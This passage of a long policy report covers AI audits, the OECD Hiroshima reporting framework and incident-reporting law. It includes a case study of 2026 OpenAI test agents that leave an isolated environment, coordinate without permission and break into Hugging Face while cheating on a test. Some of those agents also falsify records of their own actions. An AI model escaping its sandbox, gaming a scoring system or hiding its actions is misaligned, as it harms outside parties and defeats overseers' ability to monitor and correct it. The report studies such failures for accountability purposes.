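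The code lets a developer assess a risk without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model that has already gone through assessment. The second is when the developer looked for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

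Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Repeating the same tests on a slightly weaker model would waste the time of scarce experts. But the developer itself makes the initial comparison between models, and it could cause a search for evaluators to fail by offering too little money, time or access. Publishing the call, its terms and the number of applicants would let outsiders judge whether the search was serious. Even when the rule applies in full, it provides for evaluations of a model, not an audit of the whole company.

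### Access, pay and the supply of auditors

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessment of frontier AI as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had earlier or deeper access. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when they tested, what they examined and whether they published. Most assessments examined a system at a single point in time, although companies often update their systems. Some developers did not name the evaluators they had used.

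Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money. An organisation that publishes a harsh report may not see the next model before release, so evaluators face pressure to be lenient even when developers don't pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, standardising contract terms and setting waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. One possibility is a common fund that all developers pay into and that assigns the auditors.

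Many contributors to that paper work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, and would gain from greater demand for audits. Their preference for a mainly private auditing industry under public supervision therefore calls for more caution than their findings on access, which reflect poorly on their own field. They argue that governments struggle to recruit specialists and keep up with new models. Yet some of their best evidence comes from government testers at the British and American AI institutes, who found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed.

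There are also some early examples of deeper private scrutiny. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models could sabotage the company's work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. A competitor has plenty of expertise and little reason to be lenient, but it has its own interest in the result.

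Qualified auditors are scarce, and the evidence on where they work is incomplete. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that in 2024 Schellman became the first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier recognised by the American accreditation body. According to CEPA, the British body accredited its first certifier only in January 2026, more than two years after the standard appeared. The UN panel found that many advanced economies lack the expertise to test the most capable models, which suggests that the shortage is worse for model audits. Countries without their own auditors have to rely on foreign reports, which may not cover their languages or the ways their citizens use AI.

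### Whether audits reduce risk

Critics say that audits improve companies' reputations without making anyone safer, and the publicity around certificates gives this claim some support. Anthropic described its certification as independent validation of a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". A reader could easily take this to mean that the certifier had confirmed how the models behave, but a management audit examines procedures. IBM's certification of its Granite models took less than three months and produced no findings of non-compliance, and AWS's first surveillance audit had no findings either. These results could mean that the companies are well run or that the auditors were lenient, and it is hard to tell which without knowing what the auditors examined.

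The critics' best examples come from finance, where Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients, which would be hard to avoid in an industry with so few frontier developers. They also describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less.

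Defenders reply that oversight in other industries was also weak at first. The United States made some aviation certification compulsory in 1926, with the support of industry leaders who thought flying would not otherwise reach its commercial potential. It tightened the rules considerably after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956, and aviation now has a strong safety record. After the Enron scandal, the United States reformed financial auditing through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, although conflicts of interest persist.

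This history supports the defenders only in part. Aviation became safer through inspections combined with compulsory approval of designs, mandatory incident reporting and, in some cases, criminal liability. Much of the tightening followed deaths or large losses. Progress can also be reversed, as happened when regulators left too much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to the manufacturer before its fatal crashes. A weak start is therefore no reason to abandon AI audits, but there is little reason to expect voluntary ones to become rigorous without outside pressure.

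For now, the critics are more convincing about management certificates, which may improve a company's procedures but provide no direct evidence of less harm. Testing before release has led developers to fix specific faults, so the defenders are more convincing there, although how much harm those fixes prevented is unknown.

### Questions to ask of an audit report

- What exactly did the auditor examine: the company's procedures, a model, or a system in a particular use? Which versions, services and offices did the audit leave out?
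- Who chose the criteria and the samples, and could any result have counted as a failure?
- Did the auditor have only queries, or also internal records, weights and training data? What did the company refuse to provide?
- Who paid, and does the auditor sell anything else to the company or depend on it for future access?
- Did the auditor have the right to publish without the company's approval, and who decided on the redactions?
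- What did the auditor find wrong, and has anyone independent checked the repairs?
- Has the company changed the model, its safeguards or its tools since the audit?
- Could the auditor have detected a deliberate lie, or only an honest mistake?

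## Public reporting by AI developers

Most outsiders depend on public documents, unlike auditors, who may see unpublished company records. Developers disclose different things in different places, and the G7 and the OECD have tried to collect this information in one public form. Companies fill in the form voluntarily, although some laws now separately require developers to publish safety frameworks.

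### The Hiroshima code

The G7 began the Hiroshima Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Alongside the code, its members agreed a less detailed set of principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI. The code asks developers to take 11 actions:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release;
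2. find and deal with weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release;
3. publish what each system can do, its limitations and its suitable uses;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where this is feasible;
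8. give priority to research on reducing risks to safety, security and society;
9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease;
10. help to develop international technical standards, and use them;
11. manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code contains no deadlines or numerical targets. At first the G7 also had no way of telling whether anyone was following it.

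### From code to questionnaire

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers promised to monitor how companies apply the code. They asked the OECD to design the monitoring mechanism, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). CAIDP, a policy research group, reports in its timeline *Hiroshima AI Process* that twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft of it that summer. The OECD launched the final version at the Paris summit in February 2025.

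The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven parts, each linked to some of the code's actions.

| Part | Questions | Actions in the code | Example of what a company describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risk | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How it tests whether a model is ready to leave development |
| 2. Managing risk and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How it protects unreleased model weights |
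| 3. Transparency about systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Which test results it publishes |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | When it updates its risk policies |
| 5. Authenticating content | 2 | 7, 10 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI output |
| 6. Research on safety and social risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | What it invests in reducing environmental risks |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Which digital literacy programmes it supports |

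The first four parts, which contain 29 of the questions, matter most for reducing harm. Part 4 covers how a company shares information about incidents in general, but it is not a form for reporting a particular incident. In Part 7, companies can describe their work for the public good, but this reveals little about whether their products are safe. Some questions combine several requests. Question 1e, for instance, covers risk metrics, channels for reporting weaknesses and rewards for people who report them, so a company can write at length about one and skip the others.

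### An informative answer and an empty one

In response to question 1c, companies describe how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside red-teamers had worked on GPT-4o before its launch. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. For several months they had access to versions of the model at different stages of training and safeguard development. OpenAI also named outside bodies that had tested its models, including METR and the American and British safety institutes, and linked to some of their findings.

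This is informative because a reader could check it with METR. But the answer omits how many attacks succeeded, what OpenAI changed in response, and what result would have delayed the launch.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence that directs the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's own website. Anthropic answered most of the questionnaire this way. The hub may well contain what the reader wants, but Anthropic wrote that it updates the hub with each new model. Someone who follows the link a year later may therefore read about different models and practices, and the OECD's copy of the report will not show what the company originally claimed.

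The comparison covers the companies' answers, not the quality of their testing. A company with weak tests could still describe them in detail. Both companies answered "yes" when asked next whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. The field allowed only yes or no, so a company with a full-time incident team would give the same answer as one whose staff occasionally read about incidents in the news.

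### Studies of the first reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, draws on 20 submissions and summarises the practices that companies reported under each part. The OECD (2025) concluded that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk, including adversarial testing and using AI tools to study how models behave.

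The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary of the first 19 reports, gives more detail on how companies differed. Large companies often focused on risks to society as a whole, such as bias or large-scale misuse, and small ones on risks in their own sector. Companies that sell to consumers often published documentation on their models, while those that sell to other businesses often gave it only to clients. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent. A few large technology companies led the use of watermarks and similar tools.

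The companies reported all of this information themselves. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, also noted that the reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured form.

The Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two policy organisations in Washington, published a broader study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The team reviewed the 24 submissions available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed civil society groups, developers, deployers and people who designed the questionnaire. The survey drew 110 responses, but the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results cannot be generalised to the whole field. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all submitted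 reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by publication. The study is nonetheless fairly critical of large developers' reports.

The reports can be hard to compare because they differ in scope, perspective and format. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote as developers, six as deployers, and the rest took a mixed or different approach. The reports ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, according to the table compiled by Bogen and colleagues, and a third relied heavily on links. A customer comparing two answers to the same question may therefore be comparing a policy for all products with a test of one model.

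Companies were unsure who their reports were for. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and identified five audiences, including international bodies and policymakers, according to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*. About half of the respondents to the Brookings survey had heard of the questionnaire but did not know it in detail. Deployers in particular often did not realise that the reports could help them choose a supplier. A report written for the G7 is unlikely to contain the information that a deployer such as a hospital needs before buying a model.

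Most answers were general and hard to check. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the form, because many questions began "Does your organisation" and so invited a simple yes. But they also noticed that some developers of foundation models gave less detail and pointed to documents they had published themselves, even though they had the staff to answer in detail and faced the most public scrutiny.

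### The 2026 revision

Participants had asked for clearer guidance, ready-made response options and separate questions for different roles. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The OECD also simplified the form for small and medium-sized firms and added questions on AI agents.

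Several questions now combine checkboxes with space for an explanation. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, this lets readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The change should partly solve the problem of comparing reports, but it does not help verify them, since organisations can tick a box falsely as easily as they can write a false explanation.

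The revision may also reduce duplicated work. The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the new form with the EU's AI Act and code of practice, and the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* gives the results. Eighty per cent of the questions cover topics that are also in the EU rules, and 58% of those questions, or about 46% of the whole form, align strongly or partially with the rules. A company that complies with EU law would therefore have a good start but still have plenty to write.

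The OECD has moved the cut-off for reports to be included in its next analytical review from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, and has not yet published the review. Two blog posts by OECD analysts give early results from the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. The second post, *Governing agentic AI*, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of these 26 (77%) report specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, but only eight (31%) describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can use. One organisation doing this work has fewer than ten employees, so small size alone does not explain why others don't do it.

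### Who has reported

Nineteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, had reported by the end of April 2025, and 25 had done so by the end of the year. By 19 November 2026, the OECD's register showed 35 reports under version 2.0. Sixteen came from organisations that had also reported in the first year, apparently including Google. The other 19 came from new organisations, which brought the total number of organisations that had reported since the launch to 44.

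Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, among them the Paris transport operator RATP. France had no participants in 2025 and held the G7 presidency in 2026, which suggests that a government's encouragement can increase participation considerably. The newcomers include the Canadian model developer Cohere, but most apply AI or advise on it, so participation has widened much more among users of AI than among developers of frontier models.

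Meta, xAI and Mistral AI do not appear in the register. Mistral was one of more than 50 organisations that had pledged by the May launch to report under version 2.0. Only about 20 of them had done so by 19 November, though some of the rest may still be working towards the January cut-off. Amazon also made the pledge, but its only report dates from October 2025. No Chinese developer has taken part. Organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group now joined to the OECD, or that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. This seems to rule out China. Bogen and colleagues count 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima Process but whose companies cannot report, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

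### Whether unchecked reports are worth having

The OECD states on the register that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions". Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff were to check that an organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had supplied working links. Each organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate.

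The pilot rules allowed the OECD to remove an organisation from its list of participants if it gave false information, acted inconsistently with its report or let more than a year pass without a new one. But the OECD does not examine the substance of the reports, so a journalist or former employee would probably have to discover a false answer first. Late reports are easier to spot. Nine organisations that reported in the first year, including Amazon and SoftBank, had no newer report in the register by 19 November 2026, when their first reports were all more than a year old.

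Critics can reasonably conclude that a company gets publicity from the scheme at little risk. Bogen and colleagues warn that observers may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise if there is no evidence of how companies carry out what they describe. The OECD displays participants' names and logos. It says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate, but a hurried buyer could easily mistake it for one.

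Participants mostly defend the exercise for its internal benefits. They told the OECD that it helped them coordinate departments, clarify responsibilities and compare themselves with others. These benefits are plausible even if no outsider reads the report, because someone has to check whether the company has a procedure before writing that it does. However, the evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part, and none of the studies measured whether those organisations' AI systems caused less harm afterwards.

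Supporters also want to keep the scheme easy to join. Paula Goldman, an executive at Salesforce, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that divergent national rules are the main obstacle to responsible AI and that companies need a common framework. Salesforce was among the first to report and helped with the revision, so it has an interest in the scheme's success. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, expects wider reporting to help firms of all sizes adopt AI, according to IT-Online. Wider adoption is a legitimate aim, but it does not by itself reduce harm.

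A better argument for a low barrier to participation is that companies can leave a voluntary scheme if they dislike it. Participants objected when the Tokyo researchers suggested scoring the reports, although outside groups already rate the largest developers without asking them. A small firm might also give up if it had to pay an auditor before submitting a report. The argument is weak for frontier developers, which have the resources to report in detail and whose models could do the most damage.

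Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state which parts of a report an independent party has checked, who checked them, when, and what they found. This would take a small firm almost no effort, since it could answer "none", but a large firm would find that answer embarrassing. The OECD could also check a few randomly chosen answers each year. The pilot rules already allowed it to request supporting information that companies do not publish.

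### Reading a submission

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two suppliers of a general-purpose model, and only one has submitted a report. The hospital can infer that this supplier was willing to endorse certain statements on a certain date. If the statements are specific, the hospital also learns which risks the supplier takes seriously and which outsiders it has allowed to test its models. The hospital cannot infer that the other supplier is less careful, because that company may publish the same information elsewhere or may not have taken the trouble to submit a report.

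The report also does not establish that a practice works, or that the supplier applied it to the model on offer. A supplier that describes company-wide red-teaming may still have tested one product hurriedly. The hospital should also check whether the supplier writes that it "does" something or "is developing" it, and whether the report predates the model. Totals across reports need similar care because reporting is voluntary. Of the 26 reporting organisations that use agents, 77% reported looking for agent-specific risks, but the share among all companies that use agents could be much lower.

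The hospital can get more from the report by using it to question the supplier. If the supplier writes that outside experts test every major release, the hospital can ask for the date and results of the latest test on the model it is buying. It can then require such tests in the contract, which would bind the supplier even if the supplier stopped submitting reports.

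## Reporting and handling incidents

A developer's public report, usually annual, describes how the company intends to prevent harm. When harm happens anyway, other people need to hear about it within days, because the systems they run may have the same fault. The OECD has supplied definitions and a form for reporting incidents, and the EU, California and New York have set deadlines.

### Incidents, serious incidents and hazards

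Under the definitions in the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
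- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI incident is serious if it causes death or serious harm. Disruption of critical infrastructure qualifies only if it is both serious and irreversible. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

If the bank in the loan example installs an update that rejects nearly everyone over 60, and loan officers act on the results, that is an incident. If a tester finds the fault before launch, it is a hazard. Hazards are worth reporting because they reveal the same faults before anyone is harmed. The OECD does not set a number of victims or a sum of money at which harm becomes serious.

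### The OECD's form

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the OECD's common form. They collected 88 possible fields from four existing sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others. Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory.

| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
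|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the event; who is reporting; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; its developer or deployer |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether the event involved unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | None | Who suffered; effects on human rights; OECD principles concerned |
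| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data | None | Link to the training data |
| Model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task | None | Task; degree of autonomy |
| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the event; further information |

A valid report can therefore omit the date, the system and the company behind it. This makes sense for members of the public, since a rejected loan applicant may not know which model the bank uses, but much less sense for a developer reporting on its own product. Perset and colleagues let governments make more fields mandatory, and a regulator should probably do so for reports from companies.

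The form also has no fields for when the developer discovered the event or told the people it harmed, so nobody can calculate from the form how long the developer took to do either.

### How the OECD's monitor counts

The OECD's public monitor does not yet depend on the form. According to Perset and colleagues, it finds events in news reports from reputable outlets, chosen by their Alexa traffic rank, a measure of website popularity that Amazon discontinued in 2022. Each entry has a short summary and a reason for classifying the event as an incident or a hazard. The OECD plans to let people submit reports directly.

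This method misses incidents that journalists do not hear about. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which developers' AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had access to extensive non-public information from four companies, which a search of news sites could not have found.

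The monitor can also count an event twice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), dated 28 July, and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), dated 6 August, are separate entries for this breach. OpenAI had disclosed new details at a conference on 5 August, and the software presumably logged the new coverage as a new event.

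A rising number of entries may therefore mean more harm, wider use of AI or greater interest from the press. The monitor is useful for finding examples, but it cannot show whether AI is becoming safer.

### What to do after an incident

The usual order is to detect the problem, contain it, notify those concerned, investigate, publish the findings and correct the fault. Suppose the bank's faulty update has been running for a week. Loan officers are overturning more rejections than usual, and older applicants are complaining. The bank will detect the fault only if someone compares the numbers of overturned rejections and complaints and has the authority to raise an alarm.

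The person named in the bank's response plan switches the system off to contain the harm, without waiting to learn the cause. Staff then save the logs and a copy of the faulty version, because a hurried team can easily destroy this evidence by reinstalling the old model.

Next the bank notifies the applicants, the regulator and the developer. An early notice with gaps is usually better than a complete one that comes too late to help, provided the bank separates what it knows from what it suspects and promises to follow up. Other banks may have installed the same update, and they depend on the developer to pass on the warning.

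The investigators should establish what the fault was and why the tests before launch missed it. Someone from outside the lending department should lead the investigation. The published findings should include the number of people harmed, the cause and the main dates, but omit details that an attacker could reuse.

Finally, the bank reassesses the rejected applications, repairs the system and tests the repair before restarting it. Outsiders can judge much of the bank's response from the dates of the first sign of trouble, the first harm, the discovery and the notice to victims, so a company that publishes only the date of its announcement leaves out most of the useful information.

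### Legal deadlines

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Event | Deadline | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system, to a national authority | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | For most systems, no practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
| | | Death | 10 days | |
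| | | Other serious incident | 15 days | |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | In force, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed the safety chapter, to the AI Office | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Voluntary, in effect |
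| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | |
| | | Death | 10 days | |
| | | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the state Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days | In force |
| | Frontier developer, to a suitable authority such as the police | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | |
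| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, to the state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |

Reporting deadlines start at different points. Under the EU code, the deadline runs from when a developer learns that its model was involved. In California it runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and in New York from when the developer determines that one has occurred. A company that investigates slowly can therefore meet a short deadline long after the harm. The EU code partly compensates for this by requiring updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

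Definitions of an incident also vary. The EU's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's, but includes any breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, however small. The California Legislature's *SB 53* defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly. It covers theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke such deception.

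### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI described the events in a technical report in August 2026. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off. The agents communicated with one another without permission, reached the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on the test. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the activity, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

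The OECD's form could read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI agents under test at OpenAI break into Hugging Face |
| Description | Agents left an isolated test environment and entered another company's systems while trying to cheat on a test |
| How the AI system relates to the event | Direct cause; human error also contributed |
| Who is reporting | OpenAI as developer, or Hugging Face as an affected party |
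| Supporting material | Both companies' accounts and METR's investigation |
| Severity | Incident |
| Type of harm | Economic or property |
| Date (optional) | 8 May 2026 for the first known attempt to get round restrictions; 11 July for the first harm to Hugging Face |
| System (optional) | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model |
| Interaction of several AI systems (optional) | Yes, among about 1,200 agents |
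| Autonomy (optional) | High |
| Action taken (optional) | OpenAI stopped the test, rebuilt the affected systems and shut down the research model |
| Steps to reproduce (optional) | Blank in any public version |

Severity is the hardest field to fill in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. According to OpenAI, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. These accounts support a rating of "incident" rather than "serious incident". Tampering with a model that thousands of companies download would have been stronger grounds for the higher rating.

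A single date also leaves out most of what happened. The first known attempt, on 8 May, failed, and OpenAI reconstructed it only later. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.

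Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after another alert came on 19 July.

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First known attempt to first harm at Hugging Face | 8 May to 11 July | 64 |
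| Staff first see forbidden internet access to first harm | About 26 May to 11 July | About 46 |
| Responders find the internal service compromised to first harm | 5 to 11 July | 6 |
| First harm to the alert that led to discovery | 11 to 19 July | 8 |
| First harm to OpenAI informing Hugging Face | 11 to 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI informing Hugging Face to public disclosure | 20 to 21 July | 1 |
| Public disclosure to full technical report | 21 July to 26 August | 36 |

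OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. If the reporting period began on 20 July, a report would have been due on 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August under California's rule. OpenAI made a public statement before all three deadlines, although this does not replace a report to an authority.

Most of the delay came earlier. If the reporting period had started on 5 July, New York's deadline would have been 8 July and the code's 10 July, both before the first harm to Hugging Face on 11 July. California's would have been 20 July, too late to help. But the known damage by 5 July was to OpenAI's own systems, so probably none of these rules would have required a report. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

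### Which rules applied

The RAISE Act was not yet in force. SB 53 was, but Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake.

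LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the answer under existing state laws "far from clear". Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only category that could plausibly apply was deception of the developer. METR later found that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception, so the exception for tests may not help OpenAI. Reasonable lawyers could still disagree about whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow gave his view 16 days before METR published its evidence.

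How EU rules apply is also uncertain. OpenAI has signed the code, and the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits this incident well. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. That exemption may cover the research model, but it would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU. According to Reuters, the European Commission plans to open formal investigations, in which it may have to decide whether the exemption applies.

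OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A wider duty to report hazards would have helped more here than a shorter deadline.

### METR's inquiry

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged.

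Roughly 1,200 agents had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that could not be completed legitimately. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but took part anyway. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's report emphasises a search for ready-made solutions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained falsified actions, all on a small scale.

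METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the inquiry's period and questions, and could redact non-public information. METR states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. It also admits that its wish to keep good relations with companies, and not to discourage them from inviting investigators, influenced some editing decisions. This candour makes the report more credible, but it also shows how much the inquiry depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

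The main weakness of METR's review was its limited scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period reviewed as 7 to 13 July. METR's account gives a start date of 26 June, though nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. Either way, METR did not examine the warning signs in May, the later damage to OpenAI's systems, or how well OpenAI's staff had responded. Its findings are therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but they cannot settle whether managers should have stopped the tests.

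Shortly after the breach, METR had proposed much broader inquiries. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

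### The UN brief and the dispute over blame

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the breach. The brief warns about capable agents whose goals conflict with human intentions, but does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. The panel notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good argument for sharing reports. It offers practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, not recommendations.

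In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief treats a company's misconduct as a fault of its model. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. They also criticise the panel for writing as though agents had motives. In their view, corporate liability is already enough reason to act and does not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe.

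OpenAI's own chronology supports much of this. People set the impossible tasks, decided on 27 June not to stop the test and restarted testing in July. But Tucker and colleagues understate what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said about the company. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson concerns the neglect of basic cybersecurity, but considers it more serious that training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

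The brief also covers liability. In the passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, the panel calls civil liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs of unsafe activity. It then lists the difficulties: proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one firm to pay. According to Tucker and colleagues, the brief discusses how liability and insurance could encourage companies to prevent harm.

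Only some of these difficulties apply here. Weaknesses at several companies contributed to the breach, so a court might have to divide responsibility, but the losses look small enough for OpenAI to pay. The central question is probably whether OpenAI took reasonable care, which a court could judge from the decisions its staff made after each alert. Technical research into the agents' behaviour would complement liability by helping to establish causation.

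California is now testing this approach. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). He had earlier subpoenaed the company over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent. A lack of malicious intent would not defeat a negligence claim, which concerns carelessness.

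Liability works better with clear standards of care and good records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI developers have a duty to document their safety practices throughout development and disclose them to an independent auditor. A victim could then show what the developer knew and when. Revised EU product liability rules, which cover software and make some harms easier to prove, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under them, so they would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

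### Incidents disclosed months later

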